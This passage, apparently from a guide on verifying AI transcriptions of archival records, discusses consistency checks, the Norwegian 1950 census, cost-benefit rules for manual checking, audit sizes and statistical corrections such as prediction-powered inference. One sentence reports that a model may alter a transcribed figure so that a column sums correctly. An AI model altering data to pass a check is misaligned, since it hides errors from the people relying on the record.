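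The simplest rule is to check values that fall outside an allowed range. *Double–blind control of the data manager* (Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues, 2008) applied such rules to 6,446 questionnaires from a Greek health survey that one person had typed in. Software flagged unusual values, such as a height below 140 cm, and the researchers compared them with the paper forms. They also checked 800 questionnaires chosen at random.

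| Question | Errors among flagged values | Errors among random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 11 of 416 (2.6%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| Number of children | 12 of 223 (5.4%) | 9 of 800 (1.1%) |
| Age at marriage | 5 of 336 (1.5%) | 15 of 424 (3.5%) |

Mauri and colleagues recommend electronic checks over random ones, but for age at marriage the flags did worse than random selection, although the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only precision. If 3.5% of the 3,462 recorded ages at marriage were wrong, there were about 120 errors, and the rule found five of them, or 4%. It missed the rest because a wrong age at marriage is usually still believable.

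Rules that connect two values can catch plausible errors. Suppose Mary Holt's 375 dollars is one of 40 amounts in a column, and the clerk wrote the total at the bottom. If the model reads 315, the amounts add up to 60 dollars less than the total. Someone then has to check all 40 amounts and the total, but the 60-dollar gap suggests a tens digit that is off by six, such as a 7 read as a 1. A gap divisible by nine often means two digits were swapped, as when 375 becomes 357.

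Sums can also mislead, because two errors can cancel out and clerks made mistakes in addition. A model may even change a figure to make the sum work, as the test with false equations showed. Having the model transcribe the amounts and the total from separate images should make that less likely.

A similar check compares ages with birth years. Someone born in 1847 should be 33 or 34 in an 1881 census. This check would catch 34 misread as 84, but not 34 misread as 33. It would also flag many correct transcriptions, because people often gave the wrong age.

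Names can also be checked against another record of the same person, as staff in Bangladesh do when they compare owners' names with national identity records. The system there also takes the village and district from the office's catalogue of registers instead of reading them from the page, where clerks often left them out or wrote them inconsistently. This raised the share of index pages with every field correct from 7.6% to 86.8%.

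When two records disagree, either may be wrong, so Dahl and colleagues describe their comparison of machine and human transcriptions as measuring agreement, not accuracy. Links between records also depend on names, so a misread surname can leave a person unmatched or attach them to someone else's record.

### What rules miss, and what they can damage

In a medieval court case that Isom examined, the AI transcription had "Baryngton" where the scholarly edition had "Elryngton". Both look like English surnames, so no rule about spelling or length would tell them apart. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) gives an example from German patents, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote "Verkoksung" (coking) for "Versteinung", and a dictionary check would accept either word.

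Dictionary checks are especially weak against vision-language models. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted how many misread words had become other real words:

| System | Ancient Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models together | 27% | 45% |
| Kraken, a conventional recogniser | 17% | 22% |
| Tesseract | 21% | 34% |

In the bank study, format and arithmetic rules added little to the other signals because the wrong values were well formed. The documents also had no numbers with check digits, which are calculated from a number's other digits. In numbers that do have them, such as international bank account numbers, a rule can catch nearly any single misread digit.

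Rules do harm when software uses them to change the text. If a parish clerk recorded a baptism on 30 February, a faithful transcription must keep that date. Replacing it with 28 February would hide the clerk's mistake and might introduce another. It is safer to flag the date, check the image, keep what the clerk wrote, and put any correction in a separate column. Spelling needs the same care. The transcription of Tsiolkovsky's papers preserves the old Russian spelling, so software that compares it with a modernised edition will count faithful words as errors unless it allows for the difference.

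### Known hard cases and how to find new ones

Some items should be checked even when the model is confident and every rule is satisfied. Damaged pages, margin notes and mixed typefaces are common examples, and erased fields were among the worst in the 2010 US census. Names should be checked too. In the full Bengali land records, only 31% of the entries for owners' names and addresses were exactly right. Staff review nearly all of these entries because 0.6% passed the confidence threshold.

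Unusual spellings are harder to target because the model may have removed them, and a transcription with "Mooss" changed to "Moose" looks normal. An editor can instead search for the standard spellings of words the writer usually misspells. If the transcription has "recieve" in ten of a writer's letters and "receive" in the eleventh, "receive" is worth checking.

A project can find new hard cases by comparing error rates between document types, fields, styles of handwriting and positions on the page, as the 2010 census auditors did. The Greek survey team found more errors near the end of its long form and attributed them to the typist's fatigue. Position can also matter for a model, not because of fatigue but because it can lose track of where it is on a crowded page.

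These comparisons should use randomly chosen items. If staff check only low-confidence names but check amounts at random, the error rate for names will look higher than it is.

The likelihood of an error isn't the only reason to check an item. A rough ranking is

priority = chance of an error × value of correcting it / time needed to check

Suppose a surname has a 2% chance of being wrong and a doubtful comma has a 30% chance. The archive would pay $10 to correct the surname and 10 cents to correct the comma. Checking the surname is then worth 20 cents on average, and checking the comma is worth 3 cents. If both take equally long, the surname should be checked first, even though the model's confidence in it is much higher.

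### Norway's 1950 census

In Norway's 1950 census, officials wrote a three-digit code for each person's occupation. Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model*, trained a recogniser to read 2.3 million of these codes. If its confidence in any character was below 65%, the code went to a person. The team estimated that people would review 68,000 codes, or 2.9%, and that the result would be 97% accurate, about what it expected from human transcribers.

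In a random check of 3,000 codes, the recogniser had misread 131. The published percentages imply that 88 of the 3,000 were flagged for falling below the confidence threshold and that 49 of those (56%) were wrong, so the score flagged only 37% of the errors. The other 82 errors passed, which corresponds to about 63,000 wrong codes in the whole census. The true number may be somewhat lower, because in some cases the recogniser was right and the human label was wrong.

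Comparing totals had earlier exposed a worse problem. The first model did well on pages from an official 2% sample, but across the full census it produced too many common codes and too few rare ones. The sampled pages differed from the rest in ways people couldn't see, probably because of wear. The team labelled a new random sample and switched to another model.

*More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 82,177 images fell below the threshold. Another 16,156 had impossible codes such as "t4b", codes missing from the official list, or codes absent from the training data. Seven people reviewed 90,000 of these images, correcting 62.8% and confirming 31.9%. They could enter codes that weren't on the official list, because the team had found it incomplete. Forcing every code to match the list would have overwritten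 some of what the officials wrote.

For some of the rarest occupations, every reading that people reviewed was wrong. Code 333, for example, was often read as 533. These images were reviewed because they looked doubtful, so the recogniser may have done better on others with the same codes. But when it confidently read a rare code as a common one, nobody reviewed the error. The 2021 paper calls this problem "more or less impossible to solve". The software also failed to cut 7% of the questionnaires into separate cells, and the codes on those pages never received a confidence score.

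### Checking the items that no signal flagged

Only a random sample of unflagged items can measure what the signals miss. If a project checks n of its N unflagged items at random and finds k errors, then

estimated missed errors = N × k / n

In the ledger at the start of this section, the signal left 9,600 amounts unflagged. Suppose staff check 960 of them and find four errors. The estimate is 9,600 × 4/960 = 40 missed errors, so the signal caught about 60 of 100. With so few errors in the sample, the true number missed could be from about 11 to 102, so the signal caught between 37% and 85% of the errors.

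Staff should mix the sampled items with flagged ones so that checkers can't tell which ones the software flagged. The results of these checks can also improve the software's confidence score. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already have to check samples of automatically approved items, and suggest using the results to update the score.

Rare categories need a much larger sample. If one person in 10,000 holds an occupation, Norway's random check of 3,000 codes would include only 0.3 such people on average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest reviewing a random 3% of the high-confidence images, or roughly 70,000 codes. That sample would include about seven people with the occupation, even if the recogniser had recorded them all as something else.

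## How large a verification budget does an overseer need?

The number of hours of checking an overseer should pay for depends mostly on what people will do with the text. Ben Brumfield gives two examples in *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022). A search index of colonial records can often tolerate relatively low quality, but marriage certificates from the 1980s require higher quality because people still need them for death certificates and hospital treatment.

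### When is one item worth checking?

A check is worth its cost if

chance of an error × catch rate × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose a checker earns $18 an hour and needs ten seconds per item, so each check costs 5 cents. Suppose also that one item in 500 is wrong and that the checker catches half the errors, a rate Statistics Sweden often assumed.

A misspelling in a search index might cost 50 cents, because a reader may miss one page among many. A check then saves 0.002 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.0005 on average, a hundredth of its cost. An error in a drug dose that a hospital will use might cost $10,000 on average, allowing for the chance that it harms a patient. The same check then saves $10 on average, 200 times its cost.

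The rule also gives the chance of an error at which a check just pays for itself:

break-even chance = cost of the check / (catch rate × loss)

The break-even chance of an error is 20% for the spelling, so checking it makes sense only if there is a reason to suspect it, such as a disagreement between models. In Humphries's three-model test, 28% of the flags were errors. For the dose, the break-even chance is one in 100,000, so someone should check it however confident the model is.

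The dose is worth checking more than once. If each check halved the remaining chance of an error, the rule would justify eight checks. But later checks would tend to miss the same errors as the earlier ones, so the money is better spent on an independent reading.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed nearly the same rule for factories in 1986, as *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) recounts. Under his rule, a factory inspects every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects none otherwise. Deming therefore considered acceptance sampling a waste of money.

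That objection is strong when a supplier has a long record. In one example, a factory has received a million parts, and three were defective. Inspecting 260 of the next 1,000 parts raises the chance that all 1,000 are good only from 99.6% to 99.7%. An AI model has no such record on a new collection, so the overseer needs a sample to find out whether the model's error rate is above or below break-even.

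The loss from a missed error is the hardest number to estimate. For manufacturers, much of it is damage to their reputation. Instead of estimating the loss directly, an overseer can work backwards from a decision. If a check costs 5 cents and has a 0.1% chance of catching an error, skipping it makes sense only if the error would cost less than $50. Staff may find it easier to judge whether a wrong surname would cost more than $50 than to estimate its exact cost.

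The rule assumes that checkers never introduce errors. In this example they fix one item in 1,000, so the benefit disappears if they also make one correct item in 1,000 wrong.

### A budget for a million fields

Suppose an AI model has transcribed a million fields and got 2,000 of them wrong. Each check takes ten seconds. The table assumes that proofreaders catch half the errors, that models disagree on 4% of the fields, and that these disagreements include 76% of the errors, as in Humphries's test.

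| Plan | Checks | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread every field | 1,000,000 | 2,778 | 1,000 |
| Review only the disagreements | 40,000 | 111 | 480 |
| Review the disagreements and audit the other fields | 56,962 | 158 | 480 |

Reviewing the disagreements takes a twenty-fifth as long as full proofreading and leaves fewer than half as many errors, assuming reviewers settle every disagreement correctly. If they correct fewer than about 66% of the flagged errors, full proofreading leaves fewer errors.

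The audit checks a random sample of 16,962 of the 960,000 fields on which the models agreed, which takes 47 hours. If it finds at most ten errors, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of those fields are wrong. The true rate here is 0.05%, so the audit would probably find only about eight errors, which the table leaves out. Nearly a quarter of the time, it would find more than ten and fail. If auditors catch only half the errors, the audit needs about 34,000 checks and 94 hours.

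At $18 an hour, full proofreading costs $50,000, or $50 per error corrected. Reviewing the disagreements costs $2,000, or $1.32 per error. Proofreading the other 960,000 fields afterwards would cost another $48,000 and find at most about 240 errors, or about $200 per error. The extra proofreading is worthwhile only for fields where an error would cost more than $200.

These results depend on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time, starting from the plan with an audit:

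| Changed assumption | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 480 |
| Each check takes 30 seconds | 475 | 480 |
| Models disagree on 8% of fields | 269 | 480 |
| Reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors | 158 | 784 |
| Disagreements include 50% of errors | 158 | 1,000 |
| The model gets 10,000 fields wrong | 158 | 2,400 |

The time per check changes the total checking time of every plan by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. The number of errors left depends most on the model's error rate and on the share of errors that the comparison reveals. In the last two rows, the audit would very probably fail, and the overseer would learn from this that the budget is based on a wrong assumption.

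The 76% is especially uncertain because it comes from 50 English documents, on which the model's error rate was about seven times higher than in this example. On easier material, models would probably disagree less often. If 28% of the flags were errors, as in Humphries's test, reviewers could find the same 1,520 errors by checking only about 5,400 fields, which would take 15 hours. But more accurate models may share more of their errors, so a project should measure both percentages in a pilot.

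Ten seconds per check is also an assumption, and projects rarely publish measured times. Comparing a surname with its image may take less time, while finding a diagnosis in a long patient file takes much more. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), on extracting data from patients' records, calls labelling a sample by hand to test the AI "a major time and resource bottleneck". Capturing each paper form in the 2010 US census cost about $2.94 on average, according to Coon and colleagues, but that figure includes development, equipment and management, so it can't be used as the cost of a check. Software that shows checkers an image can easily record how long each check takes.

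### Pilots and small collections

Volunteer projects have set the budget as they go. In the discussion that Bastida published, the biologist Austin Mast describes a project that showed each specimen label to ten volunteers. The answers usually converged after about three readings, so the project cut the number to three. Experts now check only the fields where the volunteers disagree, which Mast puts at about 2%.

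Brumfield describes a plan for collections in which only one person has transcribed each page. Staff correct a random sample, perhaps 500 of 10,000 pages, without seeing who transcribed them. Software counts the corrections for each transcriber and each document, and staff use the counts to decide which of the other pages need review. Brumfield had no results yet. An AI project could use the same method by counting corrections for each style of handwriting.

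A small collection may not justify any of this. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, write the cost of producing data as

total cost = fixed cost + cost per item × number of items

They suggest typing the data by hand if that would take hours or tens of hours, and using existing AI tools if it would take hundreds or thousands. Automation takes time to set up and always requires a hand-checked sample. In a ledger of 3,000 amounts, an archive would have to check about 1,900 to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, so it might as well type the whole ledger.

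### What accuracy do institutions require?

An overseer who can't estimate the loss from an error might look for an official standard. US federal rules don't set a minimum accuracy for clinical trial data, according to *Measuring Data Quality*, a guide for clinical data managers. The guide reports these common limits:

| Type of field | Errors allowed per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|
| All fields together | 50 |
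| Critical fields, on which the main safety and efficacy results depend | 0–10 |
| Other fields | 20–100 |

The transcription with 2,000 errors in a million fields has 20 errors per 10,000. It meets the overall limit without any checking, but exceeds the limit for critical fields if they are as error-prone as the rest. Reviewing the disagreements lowers the rate to 4.8 per 10,000, which only some organisations would accept for critical fields. The guide recommends checking all critical fields. If there are 50,000 of them, that takes 139 hours, almost as long as the review and audit together.

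Whether a database meets a limit also depends on the counting rule. In the guide's example, one company reports half the error rate of another because it also counts fields that the software fills in automatically.

The guide also lists two common sample sizes: one more than the square root of the number of patients, or 10% of patients. Neither is based on the error rate the sample has to rule out. For a million fields, the first would mean 1,001 checks and the second 100,000. If the checks found no errors, 1,001 would rule out error rates above 0.3%, and 100,000 would rule out rates above 0.003%.

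Statistical offices also tend to set limits for each project. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C1* requires data capture plans to state the accuracy they need, and requires staff to monitor the results and act if they fall short. The standard doesn't prescribe a number, but the Bureau's contracts do. Between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the required accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.8% for check marks and from 98% to 99% for handwriting read by machine.

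Scholars who edit old books may want much higher accuracy. The Trier Center for Digital Humanities warns in *Full Text Digitization* that even 99.9% accuracy can be too low for older prints. If the figure refers to characters, it allows two errors on a page of 2,000 characters.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study protocol for using a language model to extract facts from the records of patients examined for prostate cancer, sets a much looser limit. The researchers will flag any variable with an F1 score below 0.80, and may then leave it out, correct it by hand, or test how much it affects the results. Two trained people will independently review the records of at least 200 randomly chosen patients. For 50 of these patients, a third reviewer will settle any disagreements among the two reviewers and the model without seeing their answers.

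A variable can have an F1 of 0.80 even if the model misses one in five cases and one in five of the cases it reports is false. That may be good enough for a study that tests whether clinical context improves a cancer detector, but not for treating a patient. Even if the model got a variable right for all 200 patients, the sample would rule out only error rates above about 1.5%.

### The price of a guarantee for every subgroup

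The audit of the million fields covers all the documents together, so it can miss a type of document with many errors. Suppose there are 50 types, such as wills, tax lists and baptism registers, and the overseer wants to rule out an error rate of 0.1% in each. An audit that allows no errors needs 2,995 checks per type, or 149,750 in all. At ten seconds each, they take 416 hours, almost nine times as long as the general audit. If each type has 20,000 fields, the exact number is slightly lower, at about 2,780 checks per type, or 386 hours for all 50.

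Even this estimate is too low. If the true error rate is 0.05% in every type, only about 11 of the 50 will pass. The 95% confidence also applies to each type separately, so if all 50 had an error rate of exactly 0.1%, two or three would pass by luck. Reducing the chance of even one passing to 5% would take 6,905 checks per type, or 959 hours in total.

A looser limit takes much less time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% in each type requires 299 checks per type and 42 hours in total, less than the general audit. These checks would very probably expose a type in which 5% of fields are wrong. An overseer could combine them with the general audit and save the strictest limits for the few types where an error does the most harm.

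### Correcting a statistic from a checked sample

Someone who needs only a total or an average can manage with far fewer checks. As with the ledger whose amounts were too low on average, a random sample shows how far to adjust the AI's figure:

corrected average = AI's average over all records + average of (truth − AI's value) in the sample

Suppose an AI transcription of a census records 5.0% of a million people as widowed. Staff check the records of 3,000 people chosen at random. They find six people whom the AI wrongly recorded as widowed and 12 widowed people it missed. The AI therefore undercounted widowed people by six in 3,000, or 0.2 percentage points, and the corrected figure is 5.2%.

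To find the standard error, count each missed person as +1, each wrongly included person as −1 and everyone else as 0. The average is 0.002, and

standard error = √[(18/3,000 − 0.002²) / 3,000] = 0.14 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.9% to 5.5%. It includes the AI's original 5.0%, so the sample doesn't prove that the AI undercounted widowed people.

An estimate from the 3,000 checked records alone, without the AI's data, would have a standard error of about 0.41 points. Matching the corrected figure's precision that way would take about 24,700 checks, or 69 hours instead of eight. The AI's data help because they are right for nearly everyone, which leaves only a small error to estimate from the sample.

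The correction doesn't change the individual records. The sample suggests that about 2,000 people in the census are wrongly recorded as widowed and about 4,000 widowed people are missing from the count, but staff have identified only 18 of these errors. Correcting those 18 and recounting would change the figure from 5.0% to 5.0006%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing AI labels with human ones only in the checked sample can still leave results biased, so researchers also need a formula to correct for errors in the rest.

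Survey statisticians have used a formula like this, the difference estimator, since the 1970s. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offered a general method for machine-learning data that also covers quantiles and regression. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that both methods use the same formula for an average.

The method doesn't require an accurate AI model, because the random sample measures the model's average error, whatever its size. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) extends this reasoning to surveys that weight some people more than others. A poor model still makes the result less precise, because its errors vary more.

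### Tests of the correction

Johansen and colleagues tested the correction on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. The data include each person's sex, so they could calculate the true gap between women's and men's incomes. They then set the recorded sexes aside and had a simple program guess each person's sex from their name. The program labelled about a third of the women as men, which made the gap look smaller. They corrected the result using the recorded sex of 326 randomly chosen people.

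| Method | Women's typical income as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| True sex for everyone | 44.0% |
| Program's guesses, uncorrected | 49.0% |
| Program's guesses, corrected with 326 checks | 44.3% (95% interval 40.3–48.7%) |

The correction removed nearly all of the bias. Its interval was 36% narrower than the interval from the 326 checked people alone, about as narrow as if 800 people had been checked.

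One example could be lucky, but *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test. It compares prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning, the method used for Stockholm, using labels from four AI models on four collections of text that people had already labelled. On average, both methods came closer to the result from a full set of human labels than a sample of human labels did alone. The design-based method usually beat prediction-powered inference, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than the human sample at every size tested, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

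Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Johansen and colleagues report that 500 to 3,000 labels are common and suggest a small pilot to see how much the errors vary. Neither test involved transcription, but the formula needs only the AI's values and the true values, so it should work for transcribed fields.

### When the correction needs more checks

Rare categories need far more checks than common ones. In the earlier example of a million people with 1,000 miners, the AI wrongly records 1,998 other people as miners. These errors are about twice as common as real miners, so correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the AI's data remove. With 3,000 checks, the corrected share of miners has a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for the checked sample alone. Both are too large for a useful estimate, because the true share is only 0.1%.

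*PPI++* (2023) addresses the first problem by letting the data decide how much weight to give the AI:

corrected average = true average in the sample + λ × (AI's average over all records − AI's average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The best value for the miners is about one third, the share of listed miners who are real. That lowers the standard error to about 0.05 points, still half the quantity being estimated.

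Checking all 2,998 people listed as miners is more efficient. It takes about eight hours and finds everyone wrongly listed, if the checkers make no mistakes. Staff also need to check a random sample of everyone else, because the AI may have missed some miners. If they check 3,000 of the others and find no miners, the AI could still have missed about 1,000, which is as many as the census really contains. Johansen and colleagues allow such uneven sampling as long as every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation accounts for these chances.

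Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. Suppose the AI's figure for the share of people who are widowed is 0.4 percentage points too low in the north and has no net error in the south. If the regions are equally large, a single national correction adds about 0.2 points to both. This leaves the north 0.2 points too low and the south 0.2 points too high, so the difference between them is still wrong by 0.4 points. Mozer shows that checking more records doesn't remove this bias, but correcting each group from its own sample does. At 3,000 checks for each of 50 parishes, this takes 417 hours, about as long as guaranteeing a low error rate for 50 types of document.

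The sample also has to be random. If staff skip pages that are hard to read, they will find too few errors and correct too little. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) found that every method it tested was biased when the chance of knowing a record's true value depended on that value. It also warns against correcting a model with the same records that trained it. The model has already learned those records, so its errors on them will be unusually small.

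Finally, the checkers may be wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose having an expert recheck a random part of the sample. In a simplified form, their method adds one more correction:

corrected average = AI's average + average of (checker − AI) + average of (expert − checker)

In the census example, suppose an expert rereads 1,000 of the 3,000 checked records and finds one more widowed person, whom both the AI and the checker had missed. This raises the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, to 5.3%, and the standard error rises from 0.14 to about 0.17 points. The earlier standard error was too small because it ignored the checkers' mistakes.

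In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, the method's typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the expert's answers alone when the ordinary checkers' answers were informative. The method treats the expert's answers as correct, so it can't correct a misreading that the expert shares with the AI and the checker.
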